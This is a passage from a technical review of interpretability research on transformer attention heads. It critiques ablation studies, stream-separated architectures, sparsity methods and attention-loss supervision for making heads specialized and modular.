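Precise control also requires that other behaviors stay the same. Kerce gives no steering curves for gender or Winograd and does not measure the loss on ordinary text while the heads are scaled. The only direct evidence of precise control is that zeroing the entity heads had little effect on gender. On the Winograd sentences, zeroing them caused large changes in both directions, so an engineer who scaled them down to change capitalization would also change some unrelated answers.

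A later experiment suggests that the split residual stream also contributes to steering. Kerce (2026), in *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, trained models with and without separate streams and with and without per-layer supervision, which is the four-way comparison missing here. Kerce measured how the predictions read from an intermediate layer change when the vector at that layer is moved in different directions. In standard transformers, only about 8 of 516 dimensions had much influence. Separating the streams raised this number by up to 22 even without per-layer supervision, which had a smaller effect. The experiment didn't measure the effects of ablating heads, so it doesn't show which of the two changes would make heads modular.

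### Little room for self-repair

Kerce attributes the control's small effects to the Hydra effect, or self-repair by later layers. But the ablated heads are in the last layer, so no later attention layer can compensate for them, and neither can other heads in the same layer.

The final layer normalization can still compensate for part of the loss by enlarging what remains. Whether the feed-forward block of layer 5 can help depends on where it gets its input, and Kerce gives two incompatible versions. With x for the residual stream at the start of the layer and LN for layer normalization, the equation for the frozen-stream architecture has the block work in parallel with attention:

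feed-forward output = FFN(x)

The equation for layer normalization has it follow attention:

feed-forward output = FFN(LN(x + attention output))

In the parallel version, the block's input does not contain the heads' output, so zeroing the heads does not change the block's output. Normalization is then the only possible source of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda make the same point about the last-layer heads of Pythia models, which use the parallel arrangement. In the sequential version, anti-erasure by neurons in the block could also make up for some of the loss.

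Checking the code would show which version applies. If it is sequential, Kerce could zero the heads again while holding the feed-forward block and the normalization scale at their normal values. If the effects in the control then grew to the size of those in the supervised model, self-repair would explain the difference. If they stayed small, the heads contributed little to these answers, perhaps because earlier layers or other heads in layer 5 already supplied the same information.

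That last possibility is redundancy, and less redundancy would also be a useful result of per-layer supervision. But the last layer gets no added loss, and Kerce did not ablate heads in layers 0 to 4, where the added losses act directly and later layers could still compensate for the ablation.

### Zero ablation and missing baselines

Kerce used only zero ablation, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeated its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation as a check. The choice can change which heads seem important. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone. The ranking scored 0.60 at finding known backup heads under zero ablation and 0.75 under mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance.

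Rushing and Nanda show that zeroing a last-layer head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit through the final normalization, even though the head had been contributing to that logit. Some of the positive effects on the Winograd sentences could have arisen in this way, without any interference from the entity heads.

Zeroing a head is somewhat less artificial in Kerce's models than usual, because a head with closed gates outputs almost nothing in normal operation. Closed gates could also explain the control's results. If the gates of its entity heads are mostly closed on the Winograd sentences, zeroing these heads changes very little and leaves nothing to compensate for. Kerce computed gate values for the clustering, so comparing them on the test sentences would be easy.

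A more specific test would replace the heads' output with their output on a matched sentence, for example the same text with the name in lowercase. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), such replacements preserve what the two inputs have in common, such as general grammatical processing. A drop in capitalization would then be much better evidence that the heads carry information about capital letters.

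Kerce also reports no ablations of randomly chosen heads. Layer 5 has only 15 pairs of heads, so one could ablate every pair in both models. If most pairs had larger effects in the supervised model, that would suggest it is more fragile in general. If only the entity heads had unusually large effects on capitalization, and only the anchor heads on gender, Kerce's interpretation would be much more convincing. Testing every pair would also remove the need to match heads by number.

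Kerce reports no repeat runs with other random seeds, and the confidence intervals account only for the choice of test sentences. The seed may matter a lot because it can determine which heads perform which function, and Kerce ablated only four of the 36 heads.

The spread on the Winograd sentences is the most solid result. Zeroing heads 4 and 5 of the last layer typically changed the probability of the correct answer by about 6 percentage points in the supervised model and 0.6 in the control. The two trained models do differ in their sensitivity to losing these heads, although on gender the heads had the larger effect in the control. This difference has not been traced to the layer losses, reduced self-repair or heads with separate functions.

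## Head specialization from architecture without layer losses

Kerce's supervised model and its control share an unusual architecture, which may itself produce some specialization. Two March 2026 papers by Kerce and Fox make it possible to examine this effect separately. *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* never mentions layer losses. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* lists layer losses and gates as optional extensions that its main experiments did not use, although one side experiment includes a gated model. Layer losses therefore do not seem to explain any specialization in these models.

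### Four models

For the stream-independence paper, Kerce and Fox trained four models on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. Each model has six layers, six heads per layer, and a width of 384. In the standard transformer, every head can read from and write to all 384 coordinates of the residual stream. The second model freezes the token stream, so heads can copy only information about the original tokens, but its attention is otherwise dense.

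The "late fusion" model also divides the 384 coordinates into six slices of 64, one for each head. Each head copies its own slice of a token's embedding into the same slice of the context stream and can't write anywhere else. The feed-forward blocks still combine all slices. The fully channel-separated model instead gives each slice its own small feed-forward block.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Perplexity |
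|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2 million | 1.811 | 6.1 |
| Frozen stream, dense attention | 21.2 million | 1.840 | 6.3 |
| Late fusion | 18.5 million | 1.906 | 6.7 |
| Fully channel-separated | 13.4 million | 2.102 | 8.2 |

Late fusion raises the loss by 5.2% and full separation by 16%. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rises more, by 10% and 34% respectively. The separated models have fewer parameters, which probably accounts for part of the increase.

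### Where the coreference heads sit

Kerce and Fox tested the heads on 29 pronouns, such as "it" in "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it." A head is right if it attends most strongly to the correct noun, here "key". The best head of the late-fusion model (layer 4, head 3) was right 48.3% of the time, and the best head of the standard transformer (layer 1, head 5) was right 46.9% of the time. The two heads are practically equal, since the 1.4-point gap is smaller than the 3.4 points that a single pronoun contributes.

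The late-fusion model's five strongest coreference heads are all in layers 3 and 4, while the standard transformer's best heads are in layers 1 and 3. Kerce and Fox say an analyst can go straight to head 3 of layer 4 in the late-fusion model but must search all 36 heads of the standard one. But they found the late-fusion head by searching too, and another training run could give its role to a different head, as in an ordinary transformer. The range of layers may vary less between runs, but Kerce and Fox report only one model of each kind.

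Being close together also doesn't make the heads modular. Twelve heads in the late-fusion model were right more than 30% of the time, compared with seven in the standard transformer. If several of these heads copy the same noun, they are redundant, and ablating the best one may have little effect. Kerce and Fox report no ablation of these heads.

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* reports the same 48.3% for head 3 of layer 4, presumably from the same model, and compares it with 25–30% across the heads of a dense baseline. However, the head has no advantage over the standard transformer's best head.

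A second measure, stability, is the share of heads that attend to the same noun when the two nouns trade places. It averages 42% in the late-fusion model, 19% in the standard transformer and 11% in the fully separated model. These averages come from only three pairs of nouns, and the figures for the fully separated model were 0%, 33% and 0%. The percentages also don't fit the definition, because a single stable head in the standard transformer counts as 25% on one pair, so they can't be shares of all heads. The raw counts are easier to interpret. The late-fusion model has three to six stable heads per pair, and the standard transformer has one. That is a noticeable difference in attention, but heads with the same preference could all be performing the same function.

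### Suppressing the position heads

Kerce and Fox also wanted to know whether heads that track word order are separate from heads that track meaning. Their position-dependence score compares a head's attention to the correct noun when that noun comes last and when it comes first:

score = |mean attention when last − mean attention when first|

In layer 5, the highest score is 0.276 in the late-fusion model and 0.058 in the standard transformer. Across all layers, seven heads score above 0.075 in the late-fusion model, compared with three in the standard transformer. Kerce and Fox interpret high scores in deep layers as a sign that position remains a separate, observable signal. However, the score shows only that word order affects these heads' attention, so the late-fusion model may simply rely more on position.

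Even the coreference heads are affected by the order of the nouns. When the nouns traded places in the sentences about Tim, attention to "key" changed by 0.106 for the late-fusion model's best head and by 0.098 for one of the standard transformer's best heads.

The causal test silences the heads that score above 0.075 and measures whether attention still favors the sensible noun. For 58 prompts with a tool and a container, the measure is

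preference = mean of (attention to the tool − attention to the container)

Cohen's d then divides the change in this preference by its standard deviation, pooled over the normal and silenced runs.

| Model | Heads silenced | Preference before | Preference after | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 7 | 0.0058 | 0.0008 | −0.158 |
| Standard | 3 | chart only | chart only | −0.298 |
| Fully channel-separated | 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0068 | −0.672 |

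The abstract contrasts an effect of −0.158 with one of −0.672 for "entangled baselines", but the −0.672 comes from the model with the strictest separation. The standard transformer falls between the two. If separation alone made heads modular, the model with the strictest separation should have come out best.

Kerce and Fox conclude that semantic processing in the late-fusion model remains intact, but that model's preference fell by 86%, compared with 66% in the fully separated model. The late-fusion model's d is smaller because its preference started at only about half a percentage point of attention and varied more between prompts.

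The depth of the silenced heads could also explain the result. Silencing a head can change attention weights only in later layers. Five of the late-fusion model's seven silenced heads are in layers 4 and 5, which have few or no heads after them, whereas those of the fully separated model are all in earlier layers. Unless the preference score also discounts the silenced heads' own attention, it was less able to detect damage in the late-fusion model. Measuring the change in the model's predictions would avoid this problem.

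Silencing random heads from the same layers would also help. Kerce and Fox mention a control with randomly chosen heads but give no figures for it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used such a control, matched by layer, on ordinary pretrained models and found that 17–19% of their heads do identifiable specialized work across an eightfold range of model sizes. A special architecture therefore has to improve on that baseline.

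The model with a frozen stream and dense attention is missing from both the position scores and the suppression results. Kerce and Fox write that it showed no specialization, which would mean the slices matter more than the freezing, but they give no numbers.

### Mixing between heads

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* varies how much the heads can exchange. The restriction applies to the matrices that produce a head's values and its output. If x_h is the slice that belongs to head h, and H is the number of heads, the three main options are

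independent: y_h = x_h W_h

Kronecker: y_k = w_k1 x_1 + w_k2 x_2 + … + w_kH x_H

dense: y = xW

Independent mixing transforms each head's slice separately. Kronecker mixing gives each head a weighted sum of whole slices, with one weight per slice. Dense mixing, the ordinary arrangement, lets any coordinate affect any other. For eight heads of 64 coordinates, a mixing matrix has 32,768 parameters with independent mixing, 64 with Kronecker mixing and 262,144 with dense mixing.

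Neither Kronecker mixing nor independent mixing is a special case of the other, although Kerce and Fox describe Kronecker mixing as more general. Kronecker mixing can pass a slice from one head to another but can't rearrange the coordinates inside it, while independent mixing can only rearrange coordinates within a slice.

| Attention | Feed-forward blocks | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
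| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

More than half of the performance lost to full independence comes from dividing the feed-forward blocks. A "fully independent" head can copy only its own slice, but its queries and keys still come from dense projections of all slices, so information from every slice can influence where it attends.

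Kerce and Fox recommend Kronecker mixing because it has little downside and its weights can be read as a table of which head feeds which. In the trained model, head 0 became a hub, receiving from and sending to many other heads. The largest weights grew from about 1 in the first layer to about 3.5 in the last.

Kerce and Fox also multiplied the attention scores by 16 before the softmax, which forces each head to attend almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with dense mixing and 27% with independent mixing. They suggest that Kronecker mixing does best because other heads can compensate when one head attends to the wrong token. If they are right, the recommended design preserves the kind of compensation that Kerce's layer losses are supposed to remove.

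Dividing a model into parts does not guarantee that it uses them evenly. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* examines language models with several parallel residual streams and finds that the signal and the interpretable features concentrate in one dominant stream. Initializing each stream differently reduced the effect.

### Distinct patterns and distinct functions

To measure specialization, Kerce and Fox averaged each head's attention pattern over many texts and compared the averages. For two heads with average patterns a_i and a_j, the distinctness is

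1 − (a_i · a_j) / (|a_i| |a_j|)

and the head specialization score is the mean over all pairs. It is 0 if all heads attend in the same way and 1 if no two patterns overlap. As the number of heads grew from 4 to 16 at a fixed total width, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.85 and the loss fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80.

All of these models used Kronecker mixing. Without a dense model to compare against at each number of heads, one can't tell whether the architecture contributed to the rise. The rise might happen in any transformer with more and narrower heads.

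Sharper attention also raises the score. Suppose one head prefers the first of four tokens and another prefers the second:

| First head | Second head | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.69 |

The heads have the same preferences in both rows, but the score is five times as high in the second. In Kerce and Fox's models, average attention entropy fell from 3.2 to 2.1 as heads were added, so sharper attention probably explains some of the increase.

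Heads with perfectly distinct attention patterns could still have the same function. In "The keys are old and they", one head could attend to "keys" and another to "are", and both could copy the information that the subject is plural. The score would be close to 1 even though the heads were redundant. Only ablations can show whether the functions differ, and *The Dual-Stream Transformer* reports none for single heads. It reports that removing the whole token stream raises the loss by 36% and removing the context stream raises it by 9.5%, but each stream combines the outputs of many components.

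### Sparsity and gating

Other researchers limit the number of connections a model may use. Their methods change the training as well as the architecture, but they don't assign roles to heads or add a next-token loss at every layer.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added an on-off switch to every attention edge in a trained model, where an edge is a pair of positions within a head. The switch between positions i and j is on with probability σ(q_i · k_j). They then trained the model further to minimize the expected number of active edges while keeping the next-token loss below a target. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its edges, far fewer than one per position in each head, while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The 7-billion-parameter model OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

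The researchers then looked for the smallest set of heads that accounts for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. For copying a sequence of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the extra training and 9 after. On other tasks, the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones. These results are much better evidence of localization than a difference in attention patterns, because they come from interventions. They do not show that the nine heads are selective for copying, since other tasks may depend on them too. The clustered networks of Golechha and colleagues also had smaller circuits but did not become more specialized by task.

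In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Mean-ablating everything outside a circuit preserved task performance, while ablating the circuit itself severely reduced it.

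One of these circuits determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block detect the opening mark and its type, and head 82 of layer 10 attends to that mark and copies the type. The circuit's parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but it uses only 9 of them for this task. The others may serve different purposes, so the circuit is small and necessary but not clearly selective.

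Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. One head estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, which suggested that a long list would dilute the signal. The model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method that is harder to see. The main drawback of weight sparsity is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Barez and colleagues list unstable training as another drawback.

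Gates can instead limit how many components are active at once. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on TinyStories with gates that let through only the k most relevant attention units and neurons, then removed the gates after training. With k = 4 in each layer, the circuit for completing a sentence with the right name shrank from 79 connections to 30, while perplexity rose from 5.73 to 6.58. Stricter gates did not always produce smaller circuits, since the circuit had 54 connections with k = 2.

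This result can't be attributed to the gates alone, because the training loss adds two output losses, one with the gates active and one without. The model is therefore also trained to work with many of its components switched off, unlike an ordinary model.

### Crossing architecture with layer losses

The four-way comparison missing from Kerce's experiment matters because architecture and layer losses might achieve more together than separately. Suppose the heads of four models had these invented selectivity scores:

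| Architecture | Final loss only | Losses at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Late fusion | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Here the architecture alone adds 0.15, and layer losses alone add 0.05. In the late-fusion model, layer losses add 0.20, so the combination adds 0.15 more than the sum of the two separate effects. Kerce and Fox's models fill only the left column of such a table, and they were measured mostly by attention. They can't be combined with Kerce's pair because the training data and the measures differ.

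Kerce's later steering experiment filled all four cells, but it didn't ablate heads. A similar experiment on heads would need to ablate them in every layer, match them by behavior, and compare models with similar final losses, since a weaker model may lack a function altogether. Adding a row for the frozen stream with dense attention would separate the effect of freezing from the effect of the slices.

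Testing three architectures with two kinds of loss and five random seeds takes 30 training runs. That is feasible at this size, since Kerce and Fox trained their dual-stream models on a single graphics card.

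## Training a chosen head to follow a given attention pattern

The most direct way to determine in advance what a head will do is to pick the head before training, specify where it should attend from each word, and penalize it for attending elsewhere. Layer losses and architectures with separate slices don't determine in advance which head will do what. Early experiments in supervising chosen heads took the target patterns from grammar, and recent ones often take them from images, human gaze or another model.

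### A loss on one head's attention weights

In a dependency tree, every word except the root has one parent, the word it depends on. In "She lost the keys", the root is "lost". "She" and "keys" depend on "lost", and "the" depends on "keys". A head trained as a parser should attend from each word to its parent, and from the root to itself. If A[t, j] is the head's attention weight from word t to word j, the loss for word t is

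loss = −ln A[t, parent of t]

Suppose the head distributes its attention from "keys" like this:

| | She | lost | the | keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for the score | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The loss is −ln 0.50, or 0.69. Its gradient with respect to each score before the softmax is the attention weight minus the target weight, so training raises the score of "lost" and lowers the others, most of all the score of "the". Once the weight on "lost" reaches 0.90, the loss is 0.11. Training multiplies this loss by a coefficient that sets its strength and adds the result to the model's ordinary loss.

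Swapping two heads changes this loss, although it leaves a next-token loss unchanged, so the researcher knows the head's number before training starts instead of having to search for it afterwards. However, the loss trains only the head's queries and keys and the layers below, not its value and output matrices or the layers above. The head could therefore attend to every parent correctly and still copy nothing useful, or later layers could ignore it.

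### A parser inside a role labeler

Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, gave the later layers a reason to use such a head. Their model, LISA, works out who did what to whom. In the example, it should label "She" as the one who lost something and "the keys" as the thing lost. It is an encoder, so words can attend in both directions. An early layer predicts parts of speech and predicates (here "lost"), one head in a later layer does the parsing, and the top layer's output determines the roles. The parsing head is slightly unusual because it compares queries and keys through an extra learned matrix U:

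A = softmax(Q U Kᵀ)

Training maximizes the sum of four terms:

log P(roles, given the correct parse and predicates)
+ log P(parts of speech and predicates)
+ λ₁ log P(parents)
+ λ₂ log P(grammatical relations, given the correct parse)

The third term is the attention loss with its sign reversed. The first term connects the head to the rest of the model. During training, Strubell and colleagues replaced the head's attention weights with the correct parse, so at "keys" later layers always received the value vector of "lost", even when the head itself would have attended to "the". The network can't predict the parse perfectly on its own, so later layers can label roles better by using this input.

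The inserted weights are constants, so no gradient from the role loss passes through them to the head's queries and keys, and the loss can't directly train the head to follow a different pattern. The role loss does train the values, so the model can learn what to copy from a parent while the treebank determines where the parent is.

At test time the head uses its own attention, but an experimenter can insert a different parse without changing any weights. Strubell and colleagues tried this with trees from a stronger parser by Dozat and Manning, and on the development set with the correct trees. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted roles that are right with the share of true roles found:

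| Parse used at test time | Development set | News test set | Brown test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model without syntax) | 82.39 | 83.72 | 71.51 |
| The head's own | 82.24 | 83.61 | 71.91 |
| External parser | 83.58 | 84.99 | 74.66 |
| Correct parse | 86.81 | – | – |

With its own parse, LISA performs about as well as the model without syntax. This may be partly because the later layers were trained only with correct parses, so they couldn't learn to handle wrong ones. But inserting the correct parse raises F1 by 4.6 points. Both runs use the same weights, so the difference can't be a side effect of training, and it shows that the model's answers depend on where this head attends.

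A breakdown by sentence supports this, since a better parse should help and a worse one should hurt:

| Fully correct parse from | Share of sentences | Own parse | External parse | Correct parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 26% | 79.51 | 79.03 | 79.61 |
| External parser only | 12% | 74.33 | 76.96 | 78.38 |
| Head only | 4% | 79.69 | 77.73 | 81.41 |
| Neither | 56% | 75.00 | 76.52 | 80.47 |

The external parser's trees raised the score by 2.6 points where only that parser was right and lowered it by 2.0 where only the head was right. Unexpectedly, the correct parse also adds 1.4 to 1.7 points in the middle two rows compared with a parse that already counted as fully correct. The inserted weights must differ in some other way, perhaps in punctuation, which parser scores often leave out.

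With better word vectors from the language model ELMo, the head's parsing was almost as accurate as the external parser's, finding 96.3% of parents in the news test set compared with 96.5%. Replacing the head's parse with the external one then made little difference, and on the development set it lowered F1 from 85.35 to 85.17. Using the correct parse instead raised F1 to 87.63.

These swaps are good causal evidence that later layers use the head, but they do not establish modularity. Strubell and colleagues did not remove the head, and the model without syntax did as well as LISA with its own parse, so LISA might not need the head. The swaps also do not test selectivity, because role labeling is the only task that comes after the parsing head. The model predicts parts of speech and predicates before that head acts, so no swap could affect them.

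### Linear trees in a translation model

Pham, Macháček and Bojar (2019), in *Promoting the Knowledge of Source Syntax in Transformer NMT Is Not Needed*, used a similar loss in translation. They trained one of the eight heads in a chosen encoder layer to attend from each word to its parent in an automatically produced parse tree. Unlike Strubell and colleagues, they left the rest of the model unchanged and did not pass correct parses to later layers.

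For Czech-English, the model scored 36.66 BLEU without the extra loss and 38.01 with a parsing head in layer 1 (counting from 0). The head found 90.78% of the parents in the automatic trees. By itself, this result suggests that grammatical information in the head improves translation.

Pham and colleagues then repeated the experiment with "linear trees", in which every word's parent is the word before it. These trees contain no grammar, and the head learned them with a precision of at least 99.95%.

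| Layer of the trained head | Parents found, true trees | BLEU, true trees | BLEU, linear trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.85% | 36.60 | 38.14 |
| 1 | 90.78% | 38.01 | 38.06 |
| 2 | 91.18% | 37.87 | 37.85 |
| 3 | 91.43% | 37.67 | 37.70 |
| 4 | 91.56% | 37.60 | 37.47 |
| 5 | 91.46% | 37.67 | 37.54 |

From layer 1 up, BLEU scores with the two kinds of tree differ by at most 0.13. In layer 0, where the head receives only separate word vectors and parses worst, true trees don't help and linear trees help most. Better parsing doesn't bring better translation either, since the head in layer 4 finds the most parents but gives one of the smaller gains.

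Pham and colleagues suggest that the linear target gives the model extra information about word positions, or that the loss regularizes attention, restricting the weights in a way that happens to improve learning. Their histograms are consistent with regularization, since attention became sharper in all eight heads of layer 4 when they trained one of them as a parser. They suspect that the step that combines and normalizes the heads' outputs spreads the effect. The attention loss also changes the layers below, which feed all eight heads, so the effect may spread that way too.

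A head can therefore match its target even if the benefit comes from something unrelated to its apparent function. The similar scores don't prove that the model ignores the true trees, because grammar and word positions could each help by the same amount. Inserting correct and scrambled parses at test time, as with LISA, would show whether the model uses the grammar in the head. If BLEU were the same with both, the translation would not depend on it.

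In *Source Dependency-Aware Transformer with Supervised Self-Attention*, Wang, Wu and Liu (2019) trained one head in the top encoder layer to attend to each word's parent and another to attend to its children. For "lost", whose children are "She" and "keys", the child head's target is 0.5 on each. Average BLEU on three Chinese-English test sets rose from 37.10 to 38.09 with the parent head, 38.14 with the child head and 38.63 with both. The parent head agreed with the parser that supplied its targets on 83% of words, so it learned the pattern. The gain of about 1.5 points with both heads is close to the 1.4 points that Pham and colleagues gained with linear trees, but Wang and colleagues did not try linear trees or ablate the heads.

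Another method builds the preference for parents into the attention formula instead of the loss. Bugliarello and Okazaki (2020), in *Enhancing Machine Translation with Dependency-Aware Self-Attention*, multiplied each attention score by a bell curve centered on the parent. The factor is about 0.40 at the parent, 0.24 one position away and nearly 0 far away. If all scores start at 2, the parent gets about 2.2 times the weight of a distant word. If they start at −2, it gets less than half the weight of a distant word, so the preference works only when scores are positive. This method gained up to 0.9 BLEU, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 for a version of LISA in the same experiments, but it needs a parser at test time.

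### When real trees beat dummy ones

A model that writes text from left to right can't attend to a parent that hasn't appeared yet. Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, solved this by setting targets according to each earlier word's distance from the next word in the tree. If D_j is the number of edges between word j and the next word, the target for word j is

target_j = e^(−D_j) / (sum of e^(−D_k) over all earlier words k)

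For "The keys to the cabinet are", the targets used to predict "are" would be as follows, with targets from plain word order for comparison:

| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges from "are" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Target from the tree | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Distance in words | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Target from word order | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

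The tree directs the head to "keys", which decides between "are" and "is", while word order directs it to "cabinet".

Yoshida and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 small on 1.8 million sentences, applying this loss to one head in the last layer. They tested grammar with SyntaxGym, which checks whether a model gives more probability to the grammatical continuation. A model trained without the loss scored 71.7%. Targets based on dependency trees raised the score to 77.1%, whereas targets based on random distances and word order lowered it to 69.0% and 70.1%, so the gain did not come merely from adding the loss.

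Perplexity stayed between 47.3 and 47.7 in all four models. A broad measure such as perplexity or BLEU may not reflect an improvement specific to grammar, so Pham and colleagues might also have seen a difference between their trees if they had tested grammar. However, Yoshida and colleagues trained only two models of each kind, and the word-order score had a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

Supervising a single head generally gave the highest accuracy, though models with 3 to 12 supervised heads still beat the one without the loss. Doubling the loss coefficient made the model worse at grammar. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that several supervised heads handle redundant information and leave less capacity for everything else.

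The supervised head was not ablated, so we don't know whether the better grammar depends on it. The attention loss trains all 11 layers below the head to supply the information the head needs to find "keys". Other heads might use the same information, in which case the model could stay good at grammar even if the supervised head were removed.

*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) found a similar advantage for real structure by putting trees into the input rather than supervising attention. The trees helped more than meaningless pause tokens did, particularly on tests of syntax.

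A head can acquire a tree-like pattern without an attention loss, and some heads do so in ordinary training. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, trained a multilingual model with a parsing loss on its output only. Before this training, the model's best head for English recovered 47% of the links in the syntax trees, compared with 36% for linking neighboring words. Afterwards, the best head recovered 71%, but it was a different head in the same layer. When they updated only the value matrices and the output parser, the best head was in another layer and recovered 64%. An output loss can therefore produce the pattern, but it doesn't determine which head will have it. The study measured attention patterns, so it doesn't show that the parser relies on those heads.

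### Attention losses since 2025

Many recent methods supervise attention in models that combine text with images, often by specifying a region to attend to. Most do not assign the target to a particular head. The loss in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) compares the target region with attention averaged over all heads of a layer. If the average weight on the region should be 0.5, two heads can each give it 0.5, or one can give it 1 and the other 0. Swapping the heads does not change the loss, as is also true of a next-token loss. *CAT* (2025), a method for language models, also uses an averaged attention map. It requires words causally related to the next word to receive several times as much attention as the rest.

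Other methods select heads before applying the attention loss. *Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule that picks heads that already attend strongly to the image and whose attention matches the relevant region. *QCAP-VQA* (2026), on questions about medical images, selects heads with a causal test that replaces a head's attention from a summary token with uniform attention and measures the drop in accuracy. It repeats the selection for every training run and treats the chosen heads only as places to apply the loss, not as heads with fixed roles. This is sensible because heads with the same number rarely correspond between runs. The test is done before the attention loss is applied, so it can't show how the loss affects the heads' functions.

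The wrong loss can also lead to useless attention. A system for translating sign language should attend to the hands and face, so *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) tested a loss that penalized attention to the background. In the supervised layers, attention concentrated on a few image patches in the permitted area and left out the rest. BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, fell from 36.8 to 36.5. A target that specified the whole attention distribution prevented this collapse and raised the score to 42.2.

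*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took its attention targets from the eye movements of people operating a robot by remote control. It trained the robot's model to attend to the parts of the camera image that the operators looked at, and average success on 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Real gaze also worked better as a target than generic rules for shaping attention, so the content of the target mattered, as it did for Yoshida and colleagues. The loss applies to the attention of a whole fusion layer, so the result is not evidence about individual heads.

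### Copying attention from a teacher

The target can also be another model's attention. A 2024 study found that an untrained vision transformer could gain the full benefit of a trained teacher from its attention patterns alone. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 20 teachers from 11 model families in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. They either copied the teacher's attention into the student or trained the student with a loss to match it.

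Teachers from seven families improved the student with both methods, copying the teacher's attention and training the student to match it. Teachers from the other four families made the student less accurate than training without a teacher, by up to 5.1 percentage points. For example, a small student trained without a teacher classified 63.1% of images correctly. Training it to match the attention of a model called DeiT raised this to 75.6%, while matching DINOv2's attention lowered it to 61.7%. Copying DINOv2's attention lowered it further, to 59.9%.

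The four families had components that the students lacked, such as a learned rescaling of each block's output. When Qin and colleagues gave the students untrained versions of these components, all four families became helpful. Without a teacher, adding the components made students 2.3 to 3.0 points worse, so they must have helped by making the teacher's attention usable. The effect of an attention pattern therefore depends on what the rest of the network does with the information it brings together.

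One also can't pick a useful attention pattern by looking at it. Qin and colleagues measured how well each teacher's attention located the main object in an image. The attention from DeiT's larger version scored 51.6% and transferred well, whereas DINOv2's scored 69.8% and did not.

*OISD* (2026) trains a shallower layer of a language model to attend like the model's final layer when an answer earns a high reward, and to attend differently when the reward is low. This might improve the model's answers, but it could also add redundancy if the two layers attend to the same words and copy the same information.

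### Swapping attention to test function

The loss measures whether a head has learned its pattern, and a higher score indicates that training helped, but testing whether the pattern caused the improvement requires changing the head's attention in the trained model. *CompoDistill* (2025) reports a simple version of this test, in which averaging a student's attention to an image with its teacher's at test time gave small but consistent gains. This result supports using the teacher's attention as a target, but it concerns the student's attention as a whole, not that of a single head.

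*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) tests a chosen set of heads in two models that compare pairs of images. In one condition, training could change only these heads' queries and the keys they use. Restoring the heads' original attention weights in the trained model, without changing their values, removed 74.6% of the improvement in Qwen3-VL-8B and 37.0% in InternVL3.5-8B. Doing the same for any of five random sets of heads removed at most 13.9% and 0.4%, respectively. Much of the improvement in both models therefore depends on where the chosen heads attend.

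The result varied with the training and the details of the swap. Restoring attention only from positions in the second image removed 35–42% of the improvement in Qwen but 5% in InternVL. In another training condition, the same swap removed at most 17% in Qwen and 5% in InternVL, too little to meet the paper's criterion for calling the heads necessary.

A similar swap would fill the gap in Yoshida and colleagues' work. One could replace the supervised head's attention with the word-order pattern, so that at "cabinet" the head attends mostly to "cabinet" instead of "keys", and then measure grammar and an unrelated skill, such as copying names. If the swap harmed only grammar, and swaps in other heads of that layer harmed grammar little, the attention loss would have produced a head that is necessary for grammar and selective for it.

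## Training a chosen head to play a given causal role

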